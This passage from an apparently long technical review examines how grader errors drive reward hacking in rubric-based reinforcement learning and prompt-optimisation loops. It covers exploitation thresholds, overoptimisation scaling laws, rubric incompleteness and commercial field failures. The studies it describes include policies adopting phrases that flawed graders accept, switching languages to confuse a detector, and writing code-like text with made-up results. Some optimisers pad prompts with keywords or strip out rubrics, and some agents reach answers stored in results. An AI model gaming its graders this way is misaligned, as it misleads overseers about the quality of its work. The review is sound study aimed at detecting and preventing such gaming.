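This is the formula for correcting a pass rate, applied to a single verdict. For the walking-tour grader, an accepted tour gets 0.4/0.375 = 1.07 and a rejected one gets −0.6/0.375 = −1.6. Good tours then average 0.975 × 1.07 − 0.025 × 1.6 = 1, and bad ones average 0.6 × 1.07 − 0.4 × 1.6 = 0, as they would with a perfect grader. The correction makes training noisier, because these values grow in magnitude as *J* approaches zero.

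The forward correction needs only the true-positive rate (TPR). It gives accepted responses a weight of 1 − TPR and rejected ones a weight of −TPR, which here are 0.025 and −0.975. The average weight is then zero for good tours and −0.375 for bad ones, so training makes bad tours less likely.

Standard GRPO normalises rewards within each group, which would cancel either correction, because both only shift or rescale the rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly.

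With artificial errors at known rates, training with either correction did nearly as well as training with correct rewards. In a more realistic test, Cai and colleagues used a rule-based checker that rejects some correct mathematical answers because of their form. They estimated its false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of the rejected answers. The forward correction then raised the average score of each of four policies by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker. For all four, using the small language model as the only grader gave worse results than using the checker. El Mansouri and colleagues applied a similar correction to learned reward models and report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding.

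Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on an answer's format. The false-positive rate was 20% throughout, but the false-negative rate was 5% for some formats and 45% for others. *J* was at least 0.35 for every format, so the theory of random errors would have predicted improvement even without correction. Instead, uncorrected training lowered the policy's average score from 20.3 to 17.6, while training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9.

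These corrections rely on average error rates. Cai and colleagues' own analysis shows that some bias remains if errors depend on the style of a response as well as its quality. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against false positives that a policy can learn to produce.

### Errors a policy can learn to produce

Suppose the walking-tour grader accepts 59% of ordinary bad tours but every bad tour that ends with a confident assurance about accessibility. If only 2.4% of bad tours end this way, the overall false-positive rate is still 60% and *J* is still 0.375. When 20% of tours are bad, the grader accepts 90% of all tours, so a bad tour with the assurance has an average advantage of (1 − 0.9)/0.3 = 0.33, compared with (0.975 − 0.9)/0.3 = 0.25 for a good tour. Training therefore favours the assurance over good planning. Once every bad tour includes the assurance, the false-positive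 rate is 100% and *J* has fallen to −0.025, even though the grader has not changed.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call errors of this kind systematic. They trained two small models on sums with decimals, where they could check every answer, and added specific faults to the grader. In some runs, it accepted any response containing a certain word. When the word was a polite opening, the policy learned to use it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but stopped improving too early. When the word was associated with computer code, the policy learned to write code-like text with made-up results. Gupta and Joshi report that the larger policy's success rate ended at 64.3% with the first fault and 0.6% with the second, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader.

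Two measurements of the starting policy helped explain why training outcomes differed across many such faults: how often the policy already produced the rewarded phrase, and the average advantage a correct grader would give to responses containing it. When the phrase was common, training collapsed if the phrase tended to appear in wrong answers and plateaued early if it tended to appear in correct ones. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers usually faded before they could do harm.

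A grader's initial error rate did not reliably predict how well the policy would learn. One faulty grader accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the true sum. Egashira and colleagues then limited the error to one side, which made the grader wrong less often, but the policy ended up worse. It seems to have learned to overestimate or underestimate. A grader that rejected every answer in English started with a false-negative rate near 100%, yet it only delayed learning. One policy switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive words that confused the language detector.

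Systematic false positives do not always become more common during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with ordinary programming tests that missed some faulty code. *J* was above zero, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow in any of the three model families. Nearly half of the undeserved reward still went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks where inspecting the tests could have predicted the problem. Weak tests may be harder to exploit than a grader that always accepts the same phrase, because each test has different gaps.

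A grader can also measure the wrong thing consistently. In a school mathematics experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), flipping 10% of verdicts at random did no measurable harm. A grader that checked only the answer's format preserved just 30% of the possible improvement in one run and 16% in another. The policy used the right format 97% of the time, so it had learned what the grader rewarded.

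### Predicting the first flaw a policy exploits

Training can reinforce only responses that the policy produces, so a bad pattern that the grader always accepts is harmless if the policy never writes it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tests a way to predict which flaw in the grader a policy will exploit first. The predictor is the flaw's *exposure*, which is the rate at which the starting policy produces a pattern multiplied by the rate at which the grader wrongly accepts it.

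Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Graders compared its answers with reference answers, and their verdicts were the only reward. On 471 problems, the team measured how often each grader accepted each of 14 types of response that contain no real solution, such as stray symbols or bare claims to be correct.

The policy produced these patterns on its own only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so before reinforcement learning the team fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples, and the team rotated these shares across three starting policies. This varied how often the policy produced a pattern without changing how often a grader accepted it.

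The team did 36 main runs with seven graders. In 24 runs, it used each of four graders to train each of the three starting policies, once on hard problems and once on easy ones. In nine more, it trained the policies on hard problems with three other graders, held out to test whether the method carries over. The remaining three were control runs without planted patterns. Each run lasted 300 steps of 256 responses. The team counted a pattern as exploited if the share of test responses that used it and wrongly passed rose by at least 5 percentage points and stayed there for two checks in a row.

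Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. The first column of the table shows in how many of those runs each measure ranked the first exploited pattern highest. The second column shows the chance, in the 24 runs with the original four graders, that the measure ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one.

| Measure before training | First exploited pattern ranked highest | Exploited pattern ranked above unexploited |
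|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 97.4% |
| Grader's false-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 93.7% |
| Frequency in the starting policy | 2 of 12 | 84.7% |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency. Exposure, measured in wrongly accepted responses per step, also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. Doubling it from two to four moved the start from around step 138 to around step 68.

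Higher accuracy did not make a grader harder to exploit. One grader scored 97.9% on a balanced set of the policy's ordinary right and wrong answers, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. But on hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate grader in all three runs and the original model in only one. The more accurate grader accepted two of the exploit patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original model accepted them on 13% and 37%.

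The team tested the prediction in six later runs, each with only two planted patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. In one pair, the first pattern made up 2.1% of the starting policy's responses, and the grader accepted it 61% of the time. The second made up only 0.6%, but the grader accepted it 90% of the time. Their exposures were 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 and 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 accepted responses per step. The policy exploited the first pattern earlier, although the grader accepted the second more often. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure, which matched the predictions the team had recorded before training began.

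### Why hard prompts matter

Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It occurred in 12 of the 21 runs with planted patterns on these problems, and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems, which the policy had solved five to seven times. The graders accepted the patterns equally often on both sets, so a difference in grader vulnerability cannot explain the result.

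GRPO's normalisation probably explains much of it. Suppose a grader accepts one of eight responses to a hard prompt. The average reward is 1/8, so the accepted response is 0.875 above average. The standard deviation is 0.354 (this version of GRPO divides the sum of squared differences by seven instead of eight), which gives an advantage of 0.875/0.354, or about 2.5. If the grader accepts six of eight responses to an easy prompt, each is only 0.25 above average and the standard deviation is 0.463, so each gets an advantage of about 0.5. A false acceptance therefore pushes the policy about five times as strongly on the hard prompt as on the easy one.

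In the experiments, the graders that policies could exploit accepted 19–23% of early responses to hard prompts and 61–67% of those to easy ones. An accepted response therefore received about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard prompt as on an easy one. Without the division by the standard deviation, which some versions of GRPO omit, the ratio would still be about two.

Difficulty also affects whether training makes a pattern more common. A pattern that the grader accepts 60% of the time does much better than average on harder problems, where the grader accepts 20% of all responses. On easier problems, where the grader accepts 65% of all responses, the same pattern does slightly worse than average, and training makes it less common. When Lyu and colleagues adjusted their exposure measure for this effect, it ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones 99.3% of the time. However, their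 hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast between them.

### After the first exploit

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it does not predict what happens once training has changed that policy. In six runs, the policy later exploited a second pattern that the grader accepted more often than the first. As the first pattern fills each group, the average reward rises towards that pattern's acceptance rate, and only a pattern with a higher rate can still become more common.

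Blocking one flaw in a grader does not remove the others. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern automatically rejected, and the policy exploited a different pattern in every run. Exposure correctly predicted the new pattern in three of the four. In the fourth, the grader accepted the predicted pattern only slightly more often than the policy's average response, and the pattern never spread.

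The evidence comes from one small policy, and the 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three versions of it. Without planted patterns, no run led to exploitation within 300 steps. The method covers only patterns that a developer already knows to look for, and a larger policy may discover others. The graders also had a reference answer for every problem. In open-ended work, a flaw such as a tendency to accept "a leisurely pace" as a rest break may be harder to recognise.

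## How training exploits graders and incomplete rubrics

Training against a flawed grader often improves the policy at first and harms it later. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this pattern before rubric rewards became common. The team used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used the gold model's preferences on 100,000 pairs of responses to train and check smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against one of these smaller models and compared its scores with the gold model's.

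The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let *d* be the square root of *D*_KL, the policy's distance from its starting point. If the policy writes *n* responses and the small model picks the best, the gain in gold score is approximately

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

and with reinforcement learning it is approximately

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*).

Here *α* sets the early gain, and *β* sets how quickly the grader's errors reduce it. The first formula peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). With illustrative values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 responses. Picking the best of 60,000 would lower the gain from its peak of 1.25 to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

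Simple random errors cannot explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the grader's score is the true quality *X* plus independent noise *Z*, and both are normally distributed. Then each extra point of score corresponds to an average gain of Var(*X*)/(Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)) points in true quality. If the two variances are equal, true quality rises on average by half as much as the score. For true quality to fall, the noise must have a different distribution, or the errors must depend on what the policy writes.

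Larger reward models and more preference data raised the gold score, but the returns from data diminish quickly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted *D*_KL. By this formula, increasing the comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the limit set by the data by only 41%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model.

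### Weak and strong training graders

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the same divergence in training with rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from *RubricHub*. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were the reference graders and applied the same rubrics with the same instructions.

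Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of this panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects. In science, GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit in 19.8% of its verdicts and wrongly withheld credit in 4.4%.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) provides independent evidence that GPT-4o-mini is lenient. GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model both graded 25,600 training responses. The method set aside about a quarter of the responses because the graders disagreed, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher score to 99.6% of those.

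To measure exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues identified, every 25 training steps, the criteria that the training grader now accepted but had not accepted at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three reference graders reject. Suppose a new version of the walking tour gains credit for rest breaks (weight 5), toilets (weight 3) and a timetable (weight 2). If all three reference graders reject only the credit for toilets, the rate is 3/10, or 30%.

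With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the team repeated the medical run with the weak grader and larger policies (14 and 32 billion parameters), the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The 65% figure leaves out credit from earlier in training, and it can rise simply because real improvements run out while false credits continue. It therefore does not mean that 65% of the final score was undeserved. The medical policy did improve under the weak grader. Its score from the reference panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 around the middle of training, then slipped to 0.36.

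HealthBench scores followed a similar pattern. The weak-grader policy rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%, losing about a fifth of its gain. The strong-grader policy reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450. *Rubric Dropout* also reports a growing gap between a training grader's scores and those of a stronger grader.

The panel also makes errors. On a separate set of responses marked by medical and science experts, its members had a macro-F1 of 0.79 to 0.81. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training grader, scored 0.80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. Since GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, some of its apparent errors may be the panel's mistakes.

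### Three recurring grader errors

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups. The examples here apply these groups to the walking tour.

| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|---|
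| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | "Names seats and toilets on the route" | Seats only |
| Credits something unstated | 34.6% | "States that the route has no steps" | A riverside path, with no mention of steps |
| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | "Identifies the museum's step-free entrance" | "The museum welcomes older visitors" |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy was apparently getting more credit from the same kinds of grader mistakes.

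Splitting compound criteria could prevent many errors of the first kind, but not errors of the other two kinds. When the team had the graders mark each medical criterion separately instead of the whole rubric in one request, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points, so marking the whole rubric at once was not the main problem.

### When the rubric itself is incomplete

A stronger grader did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference graders compare answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The graders preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

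The graders without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows their average ratings on these prompts and on HealthBench.

| Quality | Original, *RubricHub* prompts | Trained, *RubricHub* prompts | Original, HealthBench | Trained, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
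| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

When GPT-5.4 compared answers without a rubric, it chose the original model's more often than the trained model's in all four main runs. The result was closest in the science run with the strong grader, where the trained model won 37.6% of comparisons. Using the strong grader instead of the weak one more than halved the loss in overall quality in both subjects.

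Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the rubrics specify too much of what to include and too little of what to avoid. A language model sorted the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by what they check. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about correctness or things to avoid carried 8.6%.

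The imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but can hardly list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. A policy can therefore gain points on the walking tour by adding a sentence each about benches, toilets and cafés. If no criterion penalises invented details, the policy loses no points for mentioning a bench that does not exist.

Changes during training fit this explanation. By weight, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to 42.5%, but slipped from 51.6% to 49.6% on the criteria about correctness and things to avoid. Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

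The team also compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). But meeting more of these criteria had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were incorrect, so the longer answers seem to contain more errors mainly because they contain more claims.

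This evidence is correlational. Comparing each prompt with itself controls for differences in prompt difficulty, but training changes many features of the answers at once, and any two that rise together will correlate. A direct test would train the same policy on rubrics with different weights or added penalties. Mahmoud and colleagues leave that test for later work. They also ran each training configuration only once, so they could not measure variation between runs.

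### Are graders without a rubric a good standard?

The preference for the original model shows a loss of quality only if the graders judged correctly without a rubric. They still had instructions to score answers on completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. A policy whose answers had nearly tripled in length was likely to lose points under those instructions.

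Studies with medical experts give mixed support to broad judgements of this kind. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared its own tree of yes-or-no criteria with a holistic method. The tree's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.88 with those of six experts (1 is perfect agreement), while the holistic method reached only 0.29. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), however, GPT-4.1 rated 40 medical guidelines on broad qualities, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with those of three senior experts.

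Agreement among three graders may also be weaker evidence than it looks. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model graders were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians, so adding graders did not correct the error. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a procedure for clarifying rubrics made graders agree more with one another about the quality of summaries but did not detectably improve their agreement with human experts. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a grader against physicians on each criterion separately.

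Mahmoud and colleagues did not have physicians compare the two models' answers. Physicians would often disagree about which answer is better. In *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians chose the same response in only 55.2% of medical pairs, with a kappa of 0.47. But physicians' majority choices over hundreds of prompts would still show whether they share the graders' strong preference for the original model.

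The HealthBench results suggest that the loss may be smaller than the first comparison implies. The trained policy's score under the physicians' criteria rose by about 10 points, but graders without a rubric preferred the original policy's answers on 57% of the HealthBench prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie. Training clearly made the answers longer and more complete, and probably made them less accurate. It is less certain that physicians would prefer the original answers overall.

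### The self-internalization gap

Checking a policy against three advanced models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no other grader. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary writing resembles what it writes when given the rubric.

1. The policy sees each of 300 prompts together with its rubric and writes ten responses.
2. The method calculates the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these responses with the rubric in view.
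3. It repeats the calculation for the same responses with the rubric hidden, as in training.
4. The *self-internalization gap* is the result of step 3 minus the result of step 2, averaged over all the responses.

Suppose the tokens in these responses have a typical probability of 0.50 when the rubric is in the policy's context and 0.40 when it is not. The gap is log 0.40 − log 0.50 = −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11. The policy is then more likely to write, without the rubric, what it would have written with it.

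This is a useful target because even the untrained policy followed a visible rubric well. The panel scored its medical answers 0.75 on average when the policy could see the criteria and 0.25 when it could not.

In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and came closest to zero within 100 steps of that score's peak. Under the weak graders, the gap stopped narrowing or widened again after the middle of training, while the training grader's score kept rising almost to the end. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping when the gap was closest to zero left the panel's score at most 0.13 percentage points below its best. Stopping at the training grader's highest score left it 0.45 to 1.81 points below.

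The signal cannot detect what a rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing even though graders without a rubric rated the final answers as worse than the original model's. A developer could use the signal to notice when grader errors dominate, but would need another way to check the rubric.

### Adding a known bias to a grader

In ordinary training, many biases act on the grader at once and nobody can observe the true quality of every response. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* presents CHERRL, a test environment in which researchers add one known bias. The reward is

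*J*_biased = *J*_unbiased + *αb*,

where *J*_unbiased is the grader's usual rubric score. The bonus indicator *b* is 1 if the response contains a chosen pattern and 0 otherwise, and *α* is 0.5 in the main runs. The team records both parts of the reward, so it can see when the policy begins to profit from the pattern.

The "unbiased" score excludes the added bonus but still reflects any biases the grader already had. Two members of the team regraded a sample of responses with the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the grader's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale.

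The team trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench. For each dataset, it tested bonuses for particular words, a fixed format, a warm closing remark and self-praise, one at a time. It treated exploitation as starting at the step when the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the pattern had both passed set thresholds. Because the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, the team tried 12 combinations and used the most common result.

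To explain the differences in timing, the team used responses from the first 60 steps, before exploitation began, to calculate an odds ratio for each pattern. The ratio is above 1 if the pattern is more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones. For example, if 20% of successful responses and 10% of unsuccessful ones contain a phrase, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25.

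The table covers the six settings with exploitation and the two runs without an added bias. The last column shows each policy's final score. The health policies were scored on HealthBench and the others on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Training data | Rewarded pattern | Odds ratio | Onset step | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
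| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Warm closing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Within each dataset, exploitation began later for patterns with lower odds ratios. This is probably because, even without the bonus, training on the ordinary rubric score reinforces phrases that often appear in good answers and discourages those that mostly appear in poor ones. The evidence comes from only six runs with one small policy, and the odds ratio does not measure how often the policy uses a pattern.

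Exploitation did not appear in the other two of the eight settings, the warm closing in instruction following and the fixed format in health. The team suggests that the policy produced these patterns too rarely to discover the bonus, which fits the earlier finding that exposure predicts which flaws a policy exploits. Longer training might have led to exploitation in these settings too, but the team did not test this.

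Most patterns spread quickly after onset. The exception was the fixed format in instruction following, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses whether *α* was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The format was probably hard for the policy to write. When asked directly for each pattern, the policy produced the format 66% of the time and the other patterns at least 95% of the time.

All six policies that exploited a bias scored lower on their benchmark than the policy trained without one. Self-praise took longest to appear but lowered scores the most. All three instruction-following policies scored below the starting model's 31.7 on IFBench, while two of the three health policies kept a small part of their gain over its 42.8 on HealthBench.

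This damage could go undetected on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, which a language model grades, the instruction-following policy that had learned self-praise scored higher (10.5) than the policy trained without an added bias (8.5).

The team also built an agent that looks for exploitation in training logs without access to *J*_unbiased or the bonus. It compares responses from early and late in training, proposes a pattern and searches for the step at which the pattern begins to spread. Its best version found exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of the onset was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step in isolation found exploitation in only three runs. Every run in the test contained exploitation, so the test does not show how often the agent raises false alarms.

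### Losses hidden inside a rising total

A rubric score can also rise while the model gets worse on some criteria the rubric includes. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts from *RubricHub* and sorted the criteria into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. The total score kept rising while the score for communication style stalled. Within that dimension, scores on the conciseness criteria fell steadily.

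If *r_d* is the score on dimension *d* and *W_d* is the total weight of its criteria, the rubric score is

*r* = Σ *W_d r_d* / Σ *W_d*.

Suppose the walking-tour rubric gives 90% of its weight to content and 10% to conciseness. If a longer plan scores 0.1 higher on content and 0.5 lower on conciseness, its total score is still 0.04 higher. Training then reinforces the longer plan, even though the rubric penalizes padding and the grader applies that criterion correctly.

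The dimensions overlap, so Xia and colleagues also calculated how each one changed after removing the part predictable from the others. By this measure, both factual reliability and communication style declined. The decline in factual reliability does not necessarily mean that its actual score fell, because a dimension can decline on this measure when its score rises less than expected from the others. The fall in conciseness is easier to interpret because it appears in the original scores.

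Performance outside the rubric also peaked and fell. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 61.8% to a high of 70.8%, then averaged 67.4% over the last third of training. Between steps 400 and 600, its average response length grew by 38%.

Xia and colleagues tested whether the uneven weights were responsible, which Mahmoud and colleagues did not. Their modified training method compared responses separately on each dimension and weighted the dimensions equally. The total rubric score rose almost as much as before, but conciseness stayed higher and the late Arena-Hard average was 72.5%. When they instead averaged the five dimension scores before comparing responses, the Arena-Hard figure was lower, at 64.8%, probably because dimensions with widely spread scores dominated the comparison. This suggests that a dimension's influence on training depends on how much its scores vary as well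 as on its weight.

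## Grading errors in loops that rewrite prompts and agents

A grader's mistakes can also do damage in loops that don't train the model. In many of these, an *optimiser*, usually another language model, edits the harness, meaning the prompt, stored procedures and code around the model. The optimiser reads the grader's verdicts, proposes a change and reruns the tasks, and the loop keeps the change if the score goes up. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on loops that ran for months in commercial use, gives the fullest account of how such loops go wrong.

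### How selection exploits a flaw

A walking-tour agent's grader might count the phrase "a leisurely pace" as a rest break. Suppose the optimiser then tests two additions to the agent's standing prompt. One tells the agent to look up benches, which adds real rest breaks to half of the plans. The other tells it to call the pace leisurely, which gets credit on every plan. The loop keeps the second addition because it scores higher.

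More generally, if an edit changes true quality by Δ and the average grading error by *e*, the score changes by Δ + *e*. The loop picks the edit with the largest sum, so it can choose an edit with a large *e* over one that really improves quality.

Lyu and colleagues had to introduce exploitable patterns into their policy before training could reinforce them. But an optimiser that is given the grader's comments can write such a pattern into the prompt on its first attempt.

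Selection can also favor lucky results, even when every verdict is correct. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) examines rules that decide, task by task, whether an agent should load a *skill*, a written procedure for a type of task. Suppose an agent passes a task 70% of the time with or without the skill, and the rule skips the skill if three trials without it all pass. All three pass 34% of the time (0.7³). If the rule is scored on those same trials, its pass rate is then 100%, 30 points above the true rate. On average, chance alone adds about 10 points to the rule's measured pass rate.

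On real logs, three such rules appeared to beat always loading the skills by 2 to 3 points. On shuffled data, where skills had no effect, the same rules appeared to gain 4.5 to 6.5 points. None had a statistically significant advantage on held-out trials.

*Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in a loop that accepts a new skill whenever the total score rises. A test on 314 paired queries could measure one skill's contribution only to within about 0.04, roughly ten times the size of the differences the loop acted on.

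### Refining or choosing a single response

Wahi cites *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, a 2024 paper by Jane Pan and three colleagues, as evidence that a model can start to exploit its evaluator without being told to, even when it is only revising a single response of its own.

Choosing among finished answers carries a similar risk. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a grader picked one of four answers to each of 30 factual questions and got 3 right. Always taking the first answer got 4 right, and a majority vote got 6. The same grader did best, getting 8 right, when it could only make overrides that met a fixed certification rule. With so few questions, even the difference between 3 and 8 falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

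### Three failures in commercial use

Wahi ran loops on ten suites of test cases. In nine, agents had to find or fix faulty clauses in contracts and compliance documents. The tenth covered the quality of code in 54 directories. The report lists eleven kinds of failure, including three in which the loop turned a measurement error into a worse prompt or a false improvement.

The first error occurred in an early prototype that tuned a grader's prompt. The grader rated code from 1 to 5, and the loop tried to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. One edit replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The grader then wrote prose without any ratings, and the program that read its output filled in a 3 for each missing one. The average distance between the ratings and the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop adopted the prompt without a rubric.

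A constant score can win in this way because reference scores tend to cluster in the middle. If experts rate four directories 2, 3, 3 and 4, a grader that answers 3, 4, 4 and 5 ranks them perfectly but has a mean error of 1. Answering 3 every time halves the error, even though it gives no information about the code.

In the second case, the grader used a wrong label. A program that converted reviewers' comments into labels marked a clause as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing from the record. The agent correctly flagged one agreement for lacking mandatory tax clauses, but the label made this look like a false alarm. The optimiser responded by deleting the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

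The third failure came from a grader that gave too much weight to certain keywords, not from a faulty label or program. The grader checked whether the agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The optimiser instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of these keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the two rates may come from different sets of cases. No set of fewer than 65 cases can produce both percentages, and the compliance suites have at most 19.

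Some agents also had access to stored results that contained the expected answers. They scored 100% on all six suites in the comparison, against 35% to 89% without that access.

### Tuning the grader

One natural response to such errors is to improve the grader's instructions. The code grader needed better ones, because it gave a service that never released memory 4 out of 5 for robustness, while an expert had given it 1. Wahi tried six versions of the grader's prompt on the 54 directories. The table shows the number of exact matches with the reference scores, calculated from the report's percentages.

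| Round | Version of the prompt | Exact matches | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for similar leaks in interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before score | 28 | 0.57 |

Only the last change clearly helped, and it kept the rubric's wording the same. A language model writes its output in order, so the rationale can affect the score only if it comes first. If it comes after the score, it can only justify a number already written.

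Wahi reports this as a rise from 42.6% to 51.9%, but that compares the last round with the worst one. The last round beat the original prompt by three directories in a single run, which could be chance. The drop in mean error is somewhat better evidence. People provided the reference scores for only 15 of the 54 directories. A model tuned to agree with those people scored the other 39, so the table mostly measures how closely one model agrees with another.

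The tuning also overfitted. The final prompt matched the scores on 12 of the 15 directories used for tuning (80%). If those 15 are among the 54, it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

### Edits that people can read and undo

A developer can compare two versions of a prompt, see that the tax rules have disappeared, and put them back, but the loss would not be visible in trained weights. A person found the emptied rubric by inspecting the winning prompt.

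However, reading an edit does not always show what effect it will have. In one of Wahi's loops, an agent without file access kept trying to open files until it ran out of time. A new instruction told it to stop, but two of the four affected cases still failed because the original instruction came earlier in the prompt. All four passed when nearly the same new instruction was placed at the top, with an explicit statement that it took priority.

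Small losses can also accumulate over many edits. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), a model rewrote skills for 30 rounds without feedback. In a sample of 20 tasks, content that the model would not have written by itself disappeared 49.5 percentage points more often than other content. Repeating the grading or using other graders gave gaps of 41 to 53 points. Each version may look reasonable beside the previous one, so a developer should also compare it with the original.

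### Putting fixed checks above the grader

Wahi's remedy splits the work among several models. One diagnoses failures, a second drafts an edit, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft. None of these models can apply the edit; a coordinating agent runs the tests and changes the prompt only as a fixed rule allows.

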